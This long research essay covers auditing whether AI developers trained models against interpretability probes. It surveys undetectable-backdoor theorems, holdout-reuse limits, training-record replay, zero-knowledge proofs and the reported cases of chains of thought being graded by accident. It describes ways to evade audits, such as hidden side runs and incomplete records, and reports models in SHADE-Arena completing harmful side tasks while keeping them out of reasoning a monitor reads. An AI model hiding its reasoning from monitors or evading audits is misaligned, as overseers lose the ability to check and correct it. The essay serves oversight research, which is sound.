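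The second safeguard works only if the developer can't guess what the auditor is hiding. In Gallego's experiment, three of twelve task descriptions revealed the held-back setting by mistake, and models wrote special code for it in four programs. When Gallego removed the disclosure and repeated the runs, that code disappeared from all four. But one held-back setting was a standard size for a cryptographic hash, and a model prepared for that size without being told. A linear sabotage probe on a middle layer would be just as easy to guess. A hidden detector is more useful if it relies on something the developer can't look up, such as unpublished texts about an unusual kind of sabotage.

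### How much a verdict gives away

A pass-or-fail reply carries one bit of information, so ten replies can distinguish up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 cases. If the auditor secretly picked one of 1,024 test plans, and each reply ruled out half of those remaining, the developer would know the plan after ten replies.

The number of possible reply sequences also limits how much the auditor's replies can help a model that should fail. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) studies what happens when analysts repeatedly check their results against the same held-back data, and its argument can be applied to an audit. Suppose the auditor chooses the hidden texts at random, so that any model that should fail, and that the developer fixed in advance, has at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of passing by luck. Ten pass-or-fail replies can form only 1,024 sequences,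 so the developer's next submission must be one of at most 1,024 models. The chance that it passes by luck is therefore at most 1,024 in 100,000, or about 1%, however clever the developer is. After 20 replies there are more than a million possible sequences, so the bound exceeds 100% and no longer guarantees anything.

SparseValidate, one of the procedures that Dwork and colleagues propose, limits failures as well as submissions. If the auditor stops answering after the second failure, ten submissions can produce only 56 sequences of replies (1 with no failures, 10 with one and 45 with two). The chance of a lucky pass is then at most 0.056%. A developer whose models nearly always pass can submit many of them without learning much about the hidden texts.

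Their other procedure, Thresholdout, returns scores. The analyst can explore a training set freely but can query the held-back set only through the procedure. For each question, Thresholdout compares the answers from the two sets. If they roughly agree, it returns the training set's answer, which reveals little about the held-back set. If they differ, it returns the held-back set's answer with random noise added and deducts one from a budget. It stops answering questions when the budget runs out.

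To show the danger of ordinary reuse of held-back data, Dwork and colleagues generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-back ones, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label. No classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. They picked 500 attributes that seemed related to the label in both sets and combined them into a classifier, which scored over 63% on the held-back set. When Thresholdout controlled access to the held-back set, the reported accuracy stayed within about four percentage points of the true accuracy.

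An auditor could use either procedure by publishing a set of practice texts and keeping a second set from the same source. Gallego gives a formula for how large a held-back set has to be. For scores between 0 and 1,

N = ((k + 1) · ln 2 + ln(1/c)) / (2r²)

Here N is the number of independently drawn texts, k is the number of bits revealed, r is the most the score may overstate the true value, and c is the accepted chance that the overstatement exceeds r. With ten pass-or-fail replies, r = 0.1 and c = 0.05, the auditor needs about 530 texts. With r = 0.02, the number rises to about 13,300. More detailed feedback also requires far more texts. If each reply contained three full-precision measurements, ten replies could carry 1,920 bits, and the auditor would need about 67,000 texts with r still at 0.1.

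Reporting separate results for each detector is risky for a similar reason. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, attacked four language model benchmarks using only feedback that a leaderboard might give. When the leaderboard announced only overall scores that set a new record, the attacker's entry ranked first on the reused questions but not on fresh ones in 49% of trials. When the feedback included results by task for any entry that no earlier entry had beaten on every task, this happened in 95% of trials.

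These attacks used between 2,048 and 32,768 submissions, though, and ordinary reuse seems much less harmful. Allouah and Duchi cite an analysis of over a hundred machine-learning competitions that found little evidence of severe overfitting. However, according to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026), the organisers of the ARC Prize had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks by 2024, and they acknowledged the risk. An auditor who answers a developer a few times a year gives far fewer replies. Private rehearsal on published tests is probably the larger danger, since it needs no replies from the auditor.

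These mathematical guarantees only address the risk that a model passes by luck in the choice of hidden texts, so they don't cover a model that would pass on any set of texts. If a developer's training leaves nothing for a refitted probe to detect, the model will pass this kind of test however many texts the auditor holds back, and only a different kind of test could catch it.

### Secret tests and the right to contest them

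The essay *Closed-Source Evaluations*, subtitled "Public tripwires are no tripwires," argues for secrecy. It proposes that trustworthy evaluators buy up new interpretability tools, use them only to evaluate frontier models, and tell developers that a model failed but not why. It does not say how to supervise the evaluators, but suggests that this would probably be easier than building tools that still work after developers have optimised against them. A commenter doubted that, without strict regulation, evaluators have enough power to announce that a frontier model has failed.

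Secrecy makes the findings of these tests hard to check, and the tests are prone to error. Ordinary fine-tuning breaks probes about half the time, and a test that flags none of 20 controls could still flag 14% of honest models. A developer who hears only "fail" can't point out that the auditor used the wrong chat format or compared Model A with the wrong checkpoint. Other researchers can't repeat the test, so a bug in the auditor's code may go unnoticed for years. Secrecy also protects lenient auditors, because nobody outside can tell that a test is too weak to fail anyone. An accusation of breaking a public promise can seriously harm a company, which ought to be able to see the evidence and answer it.

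The two sides want different things at different times, so the auditor can resolve much of the conflict by keeping a test secret until the verdict and disclosing it when the developer contests the result. The published hash proves that the plan hasn't changed. The developer's experts then get the texts, the detector and the results for every control, and a second auditor repeats the test on the weights in custody. The auditor then has to retire the test, so each contested failure uses up one that may have taken months to build. An auditor with no other tests in reserve will be tempted to avoid disputes.

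The auditor can publish some details from the start, including the general method, the number of controls and the highest false alarm rate consistent with the results on those controls. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes standard assurance levels that clarify what a reader must assume to trust an audit. For a secret test, one such assumption is that the auditor is competent and honest, and the audit report should state that assumption. Hurtado recommends that a flag lead to a review rather than a rejection, which would also make a secret test fairer to the developer.

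### What theory says about hidden changes

Even a perfectly secret test might fail because there is nothing it could find. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor in a network that no efficient test will detect, even if the tester has all the weights and the training data. A test is efficient if its running time doesn't explode as the network grows. Such a test can do essentially no better than guessing whether a network came from honest or dishonest training. Similarly, an auditor has to determine whether Model A was trained against interpretability tools.

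The proof assumes that certain mathematical problems, including one about lattices that modern cryptography relies on, are too hard for any computer to solve in a reasonable time. A test that found the backdoor could be used to solve such a problem. The proof covers only backdoors that the trainer plants deliberately, in networks with a single hidden layer of random weights where training adjusts only the output layer. Goldwasser and colleagues call the result a proof of concept and leave open whether the backdoor would survive further training of the whole network.

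*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends this to deep networks and to testers with unlimited computing power. Its tampered and honest networks have almost the same probability distribution, so even these testers can hardly distinguish them. But the first layer must be random and stay frozen during training, and the later layers must not stretch or shrink distances too much. Ordinary language models don't meet these conditions. An earlier result covers some language models, but Bogdanov and colleagues describe its constructions as inefficient and far from practical. They also object that it requires even the honest models to contain deliberately scrambled circuits.

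A defender can succeed under other conditions. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, define a game in four steps:

1. An attacker chooses a function that answers 0 or 1, and a distribution of inputs.
2. Chance picks one input from that distribution as the trigger.
3. The attacker alters the function so that its answer to the trigger flips, while at most a share ε of all answers change.
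4. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and has to tell which.

The trigger has to be chosen at random after the attacker has committed to the original function. Otherwise the attacker could swap the labels "original" and "altered", and the defender could not tell the two functions apart. An auditor with a false reference model has much the same problem.

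If the defender has unlimited computing power, its probability of losing is at most roughly proportional to d · ε, where ε is the fraction of answers the attacker can change. Here d is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that functions of the given type can label in every possible way. If d is 1,000 and the attacker can change one answer in a million, d · ε is 0.001 and the defender nearly always wins. If the attacker can change one answer in a thousand, d · ε is 1 and the defender may do no better than guessing.

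The defender's winning strategy is to train many replacement functions, each on a small random sample of the suspect function's answers, and take their majority vote on the input in question. A small sample seldom includes an altered answer, so the vote usually matches the original function. If the vote differs from the suspect function's answer, the defender flags the input.

With limited computing power, the defender can still win for any type of function that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples. Decision trees, which answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, allow a faster defence, because the defender only has to check whether the input took an unusually long path through the tree. But if the attacker can use any circuit of reasonable size, no efficient defence exists under standard cryptographic assumptions, because the attacker can scramble the circuit so that reading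 it doesn't help.

Kaneko (2026) reports another result that favours defenders in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*. If an attacker teaches a model a hidden rule only through the labels on training examples, a defender with equally many labelled examples can recover the rule by repeating the training. Results from experiments on four language models were consistent with this. But the defender must already have examples of the trigger, and the result applies to reconstructing a rule, not to discovering that one exists.

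These theorems don't settle whether an auditor can detect training against a probe. The proof by Goldwasser and colleagues covers backdoors designed to be impossible to find. A penalty on D3's score changes how a model processes many ordinary texts, and the developer may not have tried to hide the change from an auditor, so the proof doesn't show that such a penalty is undetectable. The defences of Christiano and colleagues don't show that it is detectable either, because their defender has a particular input to judge and the auditor of Model A does not. They gave the defender an input because Goldwasser and colleagues had shown that detection can be impossible without one. Only experiments on models with known histories can show how often training against a probe leaves a detectable trace.

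Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their scrambled circuits, but they find it much more plausible that it would produce a model that is obscure in a looser sense. They add that a defender who can examine the training process may still have enough information to succeed. In their construction, the attacker builds the function from a secret key, and a defender with that key could easily spot the trigger.

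## Checking the training records instead

An auditor who can examine Model A's training doesn't have to work out from its activations whether D3 influenced it. If the developer subtracted D3's score from the reward, some program computed that score during training. The training record (the logs, checkpoints, data and code that document the run) should contain that program. Researchers now have several ways to test whether a record is true, but testing whether it is complete is much harder.

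### What the auditor looks for

| Part of the record | Sign that a probe had influence | Innocent code that looks similar |
|---|---|---|
| Reward code | A term that depends on the activations of the model in training | A separate reward model that reads only text |
| Loss terms | A term that includes a detector's score | A penalty that keeps internal numbers from growing too large |
| Data filters | A script that drops transcripts because of a detector's score | Filters for length, language or duplicates |
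| Probe calls during training | Scores that other training code, or staff, later use | Scores that go into a log and affect nothing |
| Rules for choosing checkpoints | A detector's score among the criteria | A choice based on benchmark results |

The auditor can't treat every loss term that uses internal numbers as a violation. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model trained with a "z-loss", an extra term that limits the growth of numbers in the model's last layer. The z-loss keeps training stable and has nothing to do with detection.

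Some of the checks are simple arithmetic. Model A's developer said that D2 had removed 1,200 of 400,000 transcripts, or 0.3%, so the filter's output should contain 398,800. If it contains 388,000, the filter removed 12,000, or 3%. If the developer kept the unfiltered transcripts, the auditor can also run D2 on them and see whether it picks out the same 1,200.

Reading code and logs takes little computing power, but it takes a lot of time from people who understand the training system, and the developer has to show them its trade secrets. This kind of review is the best way to find accidents, such as the error that let Anthropic's reward code read chains of thought. But it can't establish that the recorded code produced the weights. Depositing hashes of the logs during training doesn't solve this. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) points out that doing so doesn't make the logged values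 true.

### Replaying segments of the run

The auditor can test whether a record is true by repeating some of the training. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed that the trainer save checkpoints throughout the run, along with the data and settings used between them. A verifier loads one checkpoint, repeats the training up to the next, and measures how far the result is from the saved version. To allow for rounding errors, the verifier accepts any distance below a tolerance, which it has to calibrate beforehand for the hardware, model and settings. To save work, it replays only the largest updates, because honest updates tend to be small and errors in a forged record should be easiest to see in the large ones.

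Researchers later showed that dishonest trainers could forge such records with less work than honest training takes. Newer schemes make the trainer commit to the record before anyone decides which parts to replay. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scheme in which the trainer posts a hash covering all the checkpoints from each pass through the data. The verifier then picks segments using random numbers generated after the hash is public.

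Suppose Model A's record has 1,000 segments. In ten of them (1%), the developer penalised the model for setting off D3 and left the penalty out of the record. The auditor replays 100 segments chosen at random. The chance that all ten false segments escape is

900/1,000 × 899/999 × … × 891/991 ≈ 0.35

so the auditor has about a 65% chance of catching at least one. Nguyen and colleagues use the simpler formula 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ, where s is the false share and k the number of replays. It gives 63%, slightly lower because it allows the auditor to draw the same segment twice.

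| False segments out of 1,000 | Chance of catching one with 100 replays | Replays needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 950 |
| 10 | 65% | 258 |
| 100 | More than 99.9% | 29 |

Replay therefore works very well for revealing a hidden penalty that the developer applied throughout training, but poorly if the penalty was brief. Replaying only the end of the run doesn't solve this problem. Each replay starts from a saved checkpoint, so the segments after a false one can be correct continuations of weights that D3 had already influenced.

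A successful replay also shows only that the record matches the computation. If the reward code openly includes D3, the segment will replay without a mismatch, and the auditor has to find the violation by reading the code. In reinforcement learning, the replay has to recompute the rewards. If the developer stored only the reward values, an auditor could confirm every weight update without discovering that D3 had helped set the rewards.

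Nguyen and colleagues tested their scheme on networks with only 100,000 to 500,000 weights, where it wrongly rejected between 0 and 4.4% of honest runs. They also tried to recognise fabricated runs from statistics of the training process alone, but none of these detectors succeeded, and only the replays worked. Verification required 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as training the network once, mostly because the verifier also trained a reference network.

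Xia and colleagues worked with much larger models, but only on LoRA fine-tuning. They trained a model with 7 billion weights for 100 steps, saved a checkpoint every five steps, and planted three faults: a false loss, a false figure for the size of an update, and an update that never took place. When they checked randomly chosen steps, they found the false update size after replaying 34 steps, which took about 145 seconds, compared with 363 seconds for the training. They found the other two faults with checks aimed at them.

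They also tried choosing which segments to replay by favouring steps with unusual losses or update sizes. This cut the time for an audit by 49% and 67% when the fault was a wrong learning rate, which changes the size of the updates. When the fault was a skipped update, most of the unusual steps weren't the faulty ones, and the audit took 38% longer than with random choices. Nobody knows whether a penalty on a probe's score would make a step look unusual, so an auditor shouldn't abandon random sampling.

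### Checking which data the model saw

Another approach is to check the list of training data. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) relies on a model's tendency to temporarily overfit to what it has just seen. If the log lists certain texts as training data from shortly before a checkpoint, that checkpoint should predict those texts unusually well. The verifier can check this without repeating any training. The trainer also has to commit in advance to the random seed, the number that determines the random choices in a run. The paper's tests caught every attack on proof-of-learning known at the time.

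The method is much better at showing that the model saw the listed data than at showing that it saw nothing else. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) found that the method could not reliably detect added data. The paper's own system writes a signed entry for every update and replays 1% of the updates during training. It detected added, removed and substituted data almost every time once the change was large enough to matter. For models of up to 2 billion weights, it made training at most 19% longer. The system depends on a sealed program that runs alongside the training, which the paper assumes the trainer can't tamper with.

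For Model A, checking the data could help show whether D2 removed more transcripts than the developer admitted. It is much less useful for detecting a penalty in the reward, because the list of tasks could be the same with and without D3.

### Getting exactly the same numbers

A replay that tolerates small differences can miss small violations, and a light penalty on D3's score may change the weights very little in one segment. Ideally, a replay would reproduce every digit, but rounding makes the result of a sum depend on the order of addition. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds from left to right, it rounds to 100 after each step and ends with 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total rounds to 101. A GPU (the chip used for most AI training) adds thousands of numbers in parallel, and different GPU models add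 them in different orders.

*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) solved this for small models. The trainer computes at a higher precision than necessary, rounds the intermediate results, and records which way it rounded in close cases so that the auditor can do the same. This gave identical results on three types of NVIDIA GPU for models of up to 117 million weights.

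Exact replay has improved quickly since then:

- Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, worked out how several generations of NVIDIA GPUs round and order their sums. An auditor can now reproduce those GPUs' matrix multiplications exactly on an ordinary processor.
- Xia and colleagues replayed 2,100 fine-tuning steps on models of 7 to 14 billion weights, and every one matched exactly. The auditor needed the same type of hardware and software as the trainer. At 7 billion weights, making the run repeatable and recording it added 13 to 50% to the training time.
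- Donaghy and colleagues pretrained a model with 1.6 billion weights so that anyone can repeat any step on a different kind of computer, including a laptop processor, and get the same result. Training cost about five times as much as an ordinary run. There are too many steps for one person to check, so they invite many volunteers to check a few each.
- *CertiSum* (2026) describes training that gives identical results on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs, and when the developer changes how the work is divided among machines. It uses numbers of only four bits for much of the calculation, and is often faster than training in the common 16-bit format.

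If the *CertiSum* result holds for frontier models, cost will no longer be a good reason for a developer to refuse exact replay. A developer that trains in another format would still have to change its methods.

Some researchers measure rounding differences and tolerate them. Su, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *OVIG*, had ten GPUs repeat honest training, set limits based on how much the gradients differed, and rejected any training segment that exceeded them. The system increased computation by 14.3%. When they reused the limits under new conditions, such as other datasets or GPUs, it wrongly rejected 0.055% of honest segments on average and 1.1% at worst. They don't claim to catch violations that keep the gradients within the limits, so exact replay would be better for finding a light penalty.

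Reinforcement learning is harder to replay, since one different token in an episode can change everything after it. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes how the company Thinking Machines Lab got identical output from a model in 1,000 repeated runs, which slowed the model by about 61.5%. The developers of SGLang, a program for running language models, reduced the slowdown to about 34% and helped make whole reinforcement learning runs reproducible. vLLM's *Reproducibility* page gives instructions for doing this with open software, with a 0.5-billion-weight model as the example. An auditor could therefore ask for replayable reinforcement learning today, but should expect a frontier developer to object to the slowdown.

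### Secure hardware

Replay requires the developer to reveal data, code and checkpoints to the auditor. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a chip that runs a program without letting the machine's owner change it, and signs a statement identifying the program. An auditor could confirm that the training code contains no detector, approve it once, and later check the signature. The protected program would have to include the reward calculation as well as the weight updates.

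This is fast, but the auditor has to trust the chip's maker. Su and colleagues cite recent work showing that AI programs in such environments can still be attacked through the chip's design or the surrounding computer. Purpose-built chips might be safer, but Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang estimated in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (June 2026) that they would take six to ten years to design, manufacture, certify and install.

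*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* suggests that devices attached to the network could record the traffic between a data centre's machines, and inspectors could rerun random samples on computers with no outside connection. The recorded traffic would give inspectors evidence that doesn't come from the developer's own records. It could show that the recorded run took place on those machines, but inspectors would still have to read the code to find out whether the run used a probe.

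*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that states could verify many possible AI agreements without speculative technology, and some of them with existing hardware. A promise not to train against probes is probably among the harder ones to verify, since a developer can break it by adding a single term to the reward, without changing how much computing power it uses.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

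A zero-knowledge proof lets anyone check that a calculation was done correctly without seeing its private inputs. A developer could in principle use one to prove, without revealing the weights or data, that its declared code turned one checkpoint into the next. The auditor wouldn't have to trust the developer or a chip maker.

The proofs are quick to check but slow to produce. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, report that proving a single LoRA fine-tuning step with the system they describe takes 122 to 249 seconds on models of 3 to 13 billion weights, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. At that rate, a run of 1,000 steps would take between 34 and 69 hours to prove on one GPU. Full training takes even longer to prove. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, cite 15 minutes per training step for a small image-recognition network, and call proving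 every step impractical for large language models with current techniques.

Liang and colleagues therefore leave training out of the proof. The developer commits to the finished weights, the auditor chooses some texts, and the developer proves what score the model gets on them. For a model with 13 billion weights, the main operations take 131 seconds to prove. An auditor might use this method to test a model whose weights the developer won't share, but the proof provides no evidence about how the developer trained the model.

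Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues are much more optimistic about checking training. In their design, the developer publishes hashes of intermediate results during the run, and devices on the network record hashes of the messages between machines. The auditor later picks steps at random, and the developer proves only those. They estimate this would add 2 to 10% to the cost of training a model with 405 billion weights, and that a prototype would take about three years to build. So far, the design covers only pretraining of models that use all their weights on every token. It doesn't cover reinforcement learning, where a developer could most easily add a probe's score to the reward.

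Secrecy can also make a proof less useful for this purpose. An auditor has to read the training procedure to see whether it includes a detector, and *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes that zero-knowledge proofs of training usually don't hide the procedure. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues want to keep the procedure private too. They propose additional proofs that a run obeyed particular rules, such as a limit on computing power. Another such rule might be that no detector score enters the loss.

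### When the record is true but incomplete

All these methods test the record that the developer provides, which can be completely accurate and still omit the violation. Suppose the developer trained an earlier model, Model Z, against D3, and then fine-tuned Model A on Model Z's transcripts. Every segment of Model A's record will replay exactly, and the reward code will contain no probe. Jia and colleagues require a valid record for any model whose weights a run started from, but that rule doesn't cover a model that supplied only text. The auditor also has to ask which models wrote any of the training data, and request their records.

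Discarded candidates cause a similar problem. Model A's developer said that it had chosen among six finished models. If there were actually 20, the record of the released model would look the same. Nguyen and colleagues deliberately allow this in their setting, where a scientist can experiment freely before posting a run for verification, without having to record those experiments. Once the scientist posts a run, the ledger keeps it even if the verifier rejects it. An auditor could be stricter and require the developer to register every run when it starts.

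Side runs are the hardest to rule out. A team might use D3 on a small trial model to compare reward settings, then train Model A with the best ones. If the promise covers this kind of influence, the evidence that the developer broke it is in the trial's records, which the auditor may not know exist.

One remedy is to account for all the developer's chips. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes that AI chips occasionally save a copy of the weights they hold in memory. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips, and the developer would have to match each copy to a declared training run. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* proposes a way to check that a data centre's other work isn't frontier training, without revealing confidential details of that work.

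These proposals are meant for very large runs, but a side run relevant to a promise about probes could be small. Suppose a developer used 10 million chip-hours and the declared runs account for 99% of them. The missing 1% is 100,000 chip-hours. Donaghy and colleagues pretrained their whole model on 48 chips in 29.5 days, which is about 34,000 chip-hours, so the missing time would be enough to do that almost three times. A short fine-tuning run would be far easier to overlook.

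If researchers changed an environment because of a D3 score they saw on a screen, the training records will contain the change but perhaps not the reason. The auditor can compare the dates of environment changes with the times when someone ran D3, and ask staff to explain any changes that coincide with a run.

### Using the finished model to check the record

The finished model can provide some evidence about whether a training record belongs to it. Language models tend to memorise texts from late in training better than texts from early on, and *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses this tendency as the basis for a test. If the developer shuffled its data randomly and logged the order, an auditor can measure how well the model predicts each text and test whether it predicts texts later in the log better.

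Five texts can be put in 120 different orders, so if the model were unrelated to the logged run, the log's order would have only a 1 in 120 chance of exactly matching their ranking by how well the model predicts them. With 12 texts, the chance would be about 1 in 479 million. Memorization in real models is too weak to produce a perfect match, so the test checks for a weaker correlation over many more texts. Some texts are easier to predict for reasons unrelated to training, but because the texts were shuffled randomly, this is as likely to weaken the correlation as to strengthen it.

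The shuffle gives the test a known false alarm rate without matched controls, as does a publisher's random choice of a hidden identifier. Kuditipudi and colleagues tried the test on more than 40 fine-tuned versions of open models with 1 to 12 billion weights, using the data order from the original models' pretraining. In all but six cases, the probability of a correlation at least as strong arising by chance was at most about 1 in 100 million.

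If Model A shows no correlation with its logged data order, the auditor should ask whether the developer supplied the log of another run, though the six exceptions show that a weak result isn't proof of a false log. Running the same test on the reference checkpoint helps to expose a false reference from an unrelated run. A strong result doesn't prove that the log is complete, because the test worked on models that other people had trained further. If the developer had penalised Model A after pretraining for setting off D3, the memory of the pretraining order would probably survive, and the log would still pass the test.

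Forensic results can also help the auditor decide what to replay. If D3's accuracy falls sharply between two of Model A's saved checkpoints, the auditor should replay the segments between them. Suppose the auditor uses 20 of the 100 replays on such segments and chooses the other 80 at random. If none of those 20 segments is false, the chance of catching one of the ten false segments falls only from 65% to 57.5%. If a hidden penalty did cause D3's drop, the 20 targeted replays could find it at once.

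### How records and forensic tests compare

When the developer cooperates and has kept good records, the records are usually stronger evidence than forensic tests. If a refitted probe loses accuracy, the auditor still has to consider innocent explanations, but a line of reward code that subtracts D3's score needs very little interpretation. Records can also reveal influence that leaves no mark on the weights, such as a choice among finished models. Forensic tests are most useful when records are missing or incomplete. Everything that changed Model A's weights affects the final model, including training the developer never recorded, so a forensic test has some chance of detecting that training.

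| Evidence | What it can prove | What it can miss | Cost and scale so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs and code | That the recorded code used a detector, even by accident | Anything the developer omitted or falsified | Skilled staff time, at any scale |
| Replay within a tolerance | That the sampled segments closely match the record | Small effects, unsampled segments, side runs | 14% extra computation in Su and colleagues' system |
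| Data transcript | That the model saw the listed data | Added data, penalties in the reward | No retraining needed |
| Exact replay | That the sampled segments match the record in every digit | Unsampled segments, side runs | 13–50% extra time for fine-tuning at 7 billion weights; about five times the cost for pretraining at 1.6 billion |
| Secure hardware | That an approved program ran on a particular machine | Flaws in the hardware, work on other machines | Fast, but requires trust in the chip maker |
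| Zero-knowledge proof | That a stated computation was correct, with the weights kept secret | Anything outside that computation | About 1,000 times the cost of a fine-tuning step, at up to 13 billion weights |
| Data-order test on the finished model | That the model descends from the logged run | Any training added later, and the use of a probe | Queries only, on models of 1–12 billion weights |
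| Probe tests with matched controls | That the model differs from honestly trained ones | Influence that leaves no trace, and models on which refitted probes recover | Many repeats of the disputed stage, too expensive for frontier models |
| Patterns in activations and weights | That something unusual changed the model | Small changes, and whether a probe caused them | Cheap to measure, but needs the same controls |

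## What happened when companies found they had graded chains of thought

Anthropic and OpenAI both found that they had graded their models' chains of thought during training. These are the closest real cases to a broken promise about probes, but the graders were given written reasoning rather than activations. The pressure on the reasoning was also probably much weaker than the pressure from a deliberate penalty on D3's score would be, because the grading was accidental and the graders were mostly scoring something else. The cases are still useful to an auditor because both companies knew what had gone wrong in training and then tested the finished models for signs of it.

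### Three incidents at Anthropic

The earliest incident involved Claude Opus 4. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed a pilot risk report on the model by Anthropic (2025). Its follow-up questions helped Anthropic notice that staff had misunderstood one another about training methods that could make chains of thought harder to monitor. Redwood Research attributes the incident to unclear priorities, since Anthropic hadn't firmly decided whether to avoid grading the reasoning. Anthropic later said the review had supported training changes meant to make its models' reasoning more faithful and easier to monitor. In December 2025, it added a paragraph to its Claude Opus 4.5 documentation clarifying that it still refrained from training on the chain of thought.

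The problem recurred with the next model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, published in February, disclosed that a technical error had let the reward depend on the model's reasoning in under 0.01% of training episodes. In all of these episodes, a simulated user asked for a long report on a topic related to misuse. The episodes were concentrated late in training, which Redwood considers a particularly influential stage.

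The reward-code error disclosed two months later in Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) was much larger. It exposed the chain of thought to the reward code in about 8% of the reinforcement learning episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. These episodes were limited to operating a computer through its graphical interface, office tasks, and a small set of science and mathematics environments. Some of the reward code used preference models, which score a response by how much people would probably like it, so the reasoning could affect the score even though no one had written a rule about it. The error also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, but Anthropic gives the 8% figure only for Mythos Preview.

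Anthropic doesn't know whether the error changed how Mythos Preview reasons. It finds it plausible that the model became somewhat better at keeping secrets or at reasoning without writing its thoughts down. It concluded that this and other process errors posed no significant safety risk at the model's level of capability, but that more capable models would require more rigour. Anthropic discussed the subject again in its August 2026 risk report. Commenting on the report, Zvi Mowshowitz described the amount of grading pressure on the reasoning as "quite a lot".

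Anthropic's descriptions of the two technical errors don't explain how staff found them. Redwood estimates that someone who knew to look for chains of thought should have been able to find the larger error in a few hours by reading 100 random samples of exactly what the reward function received. The table shows how well this check would work for exposures of different sizes, including one at OpenAI.

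| Model | Share of episodes exposed | Chance that 100 random samples include one | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | About 8% | 99.98% | 36 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.5% | 78% | 199 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, smaller error | Under 0.01% | Under 1% | About 30,000 or more |

Redwood also suggests changing only the chain of thought in an episode and seeing whether the reward changes, a check that a program could run on far more episodes. An auditor of Model A could adapt this to probes by keeping the episode's text fixed, altering the activations that the reward code receives, and recomputing the reward. If the reward code receives no activations or probe scores, the auditor can rule out this route for that episode.

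### What tests on the finished Claude models picked up

Before Anthropic disclosed the larger error, it had measured an odd change in Opus 4.6. In its version of SHADE-Arena, Anthropic instructs a model to complete a harmful side task without alerting a monitor. Opus 4.5 referred to the side task in its reasoning 74% of the time, while Opus 4.6 did so only 26% of the time.

Grading the chain of thought could produce a change like that. At the time, though, the only such grading Anthropic had reported for Opus 4.6 was the error affecting under 0.01% of episodes. Anthropic suggested two other causes. Opus 4.6 had learned early in training from the reasoning of previous Claude models. It also sometimes wrote text resembling its reasoning in its answers, which are graded during training.

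The larger error is now another possible cause, but the evidence for it is poor. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) states that Anthropic privately told the reviewers about methodological problems in its SHADE-Arena experiments. It also states that Opus 4.6 probably performs worse than reported.

Later results also differed among three models that the error had affected. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview describes a new round of SHADE-Arena tests with a stronger monitor. When Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 could reason at length, they mentioned the side task in nearly every attempt. Mythos Preview kept it out of its reasoning and completed it undetected in 4 to 5% of runs, compared with 0 to 3% for Opus 4.6 and under 1% for Sonnet 4.6. An auditor who saw only these results therefore could not have worked out which models' reasoning Anthropic had graded.

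Anthropic also checked whether Mythos Preview was hiding information in the wording of its reasoning. It took 9,000 pieces of mathematical reasoning from an earlier checkpoint and retrained the base model on them, once in the original wording and once in a paraphrase by another model. Paraphrasing should destroy any hidden code that depends on word choice or punctuation. The two retrained models did about equally well on mathematics problems, so the original wording probably contained no hidden code that the model needed.

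A model that leaves a thought out would also pass this test, and Anthropic acknowledges that the result doesn't show the model writes down everything a monitor needs. In response to a similar argument about Opus 4.6, METR doubted that mathematics was the right subject, because it thought a model had more to gain from hiding simple reasoning about whether to cheat than from hiding a calculation.

One commenter on Redwood's article wondered whether Mythos Preview controls its reasoning differently in software tasks than in the three exposed areas. This could be a good forensic test, because the unexposed areas would provide a comparison within the same model. An auditor would measure how often Mythos Preview mentions a side task during office work and during software work, then do the same for Opus 4.5, which Anthropic doesn't list among the affected models. If Mythos Preview mentioned the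 side task 30 percentage points less often in office work, and Opus 4.5 showed no such gap, the exposure would be a likely cause. Finding no gap would be weaker evidence that the exposure had no effect, because training in one area can change how a model reasons in others.

### What OpenAI found and how it tested the damage

OpenAI disclosed a similar mistake in May 2026. It had built a system that automatically detects training on chains of thought and run it on past training runs. According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, the scan showed that some graders had been able to read the reasoning of recent models, including GPT-5.4 Instant and GPT-5.4 Thinking. (A grader here is a language model that scores transcripts, and its scores help set the reward.) For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the faulty grader scored 1.5% of episodes.

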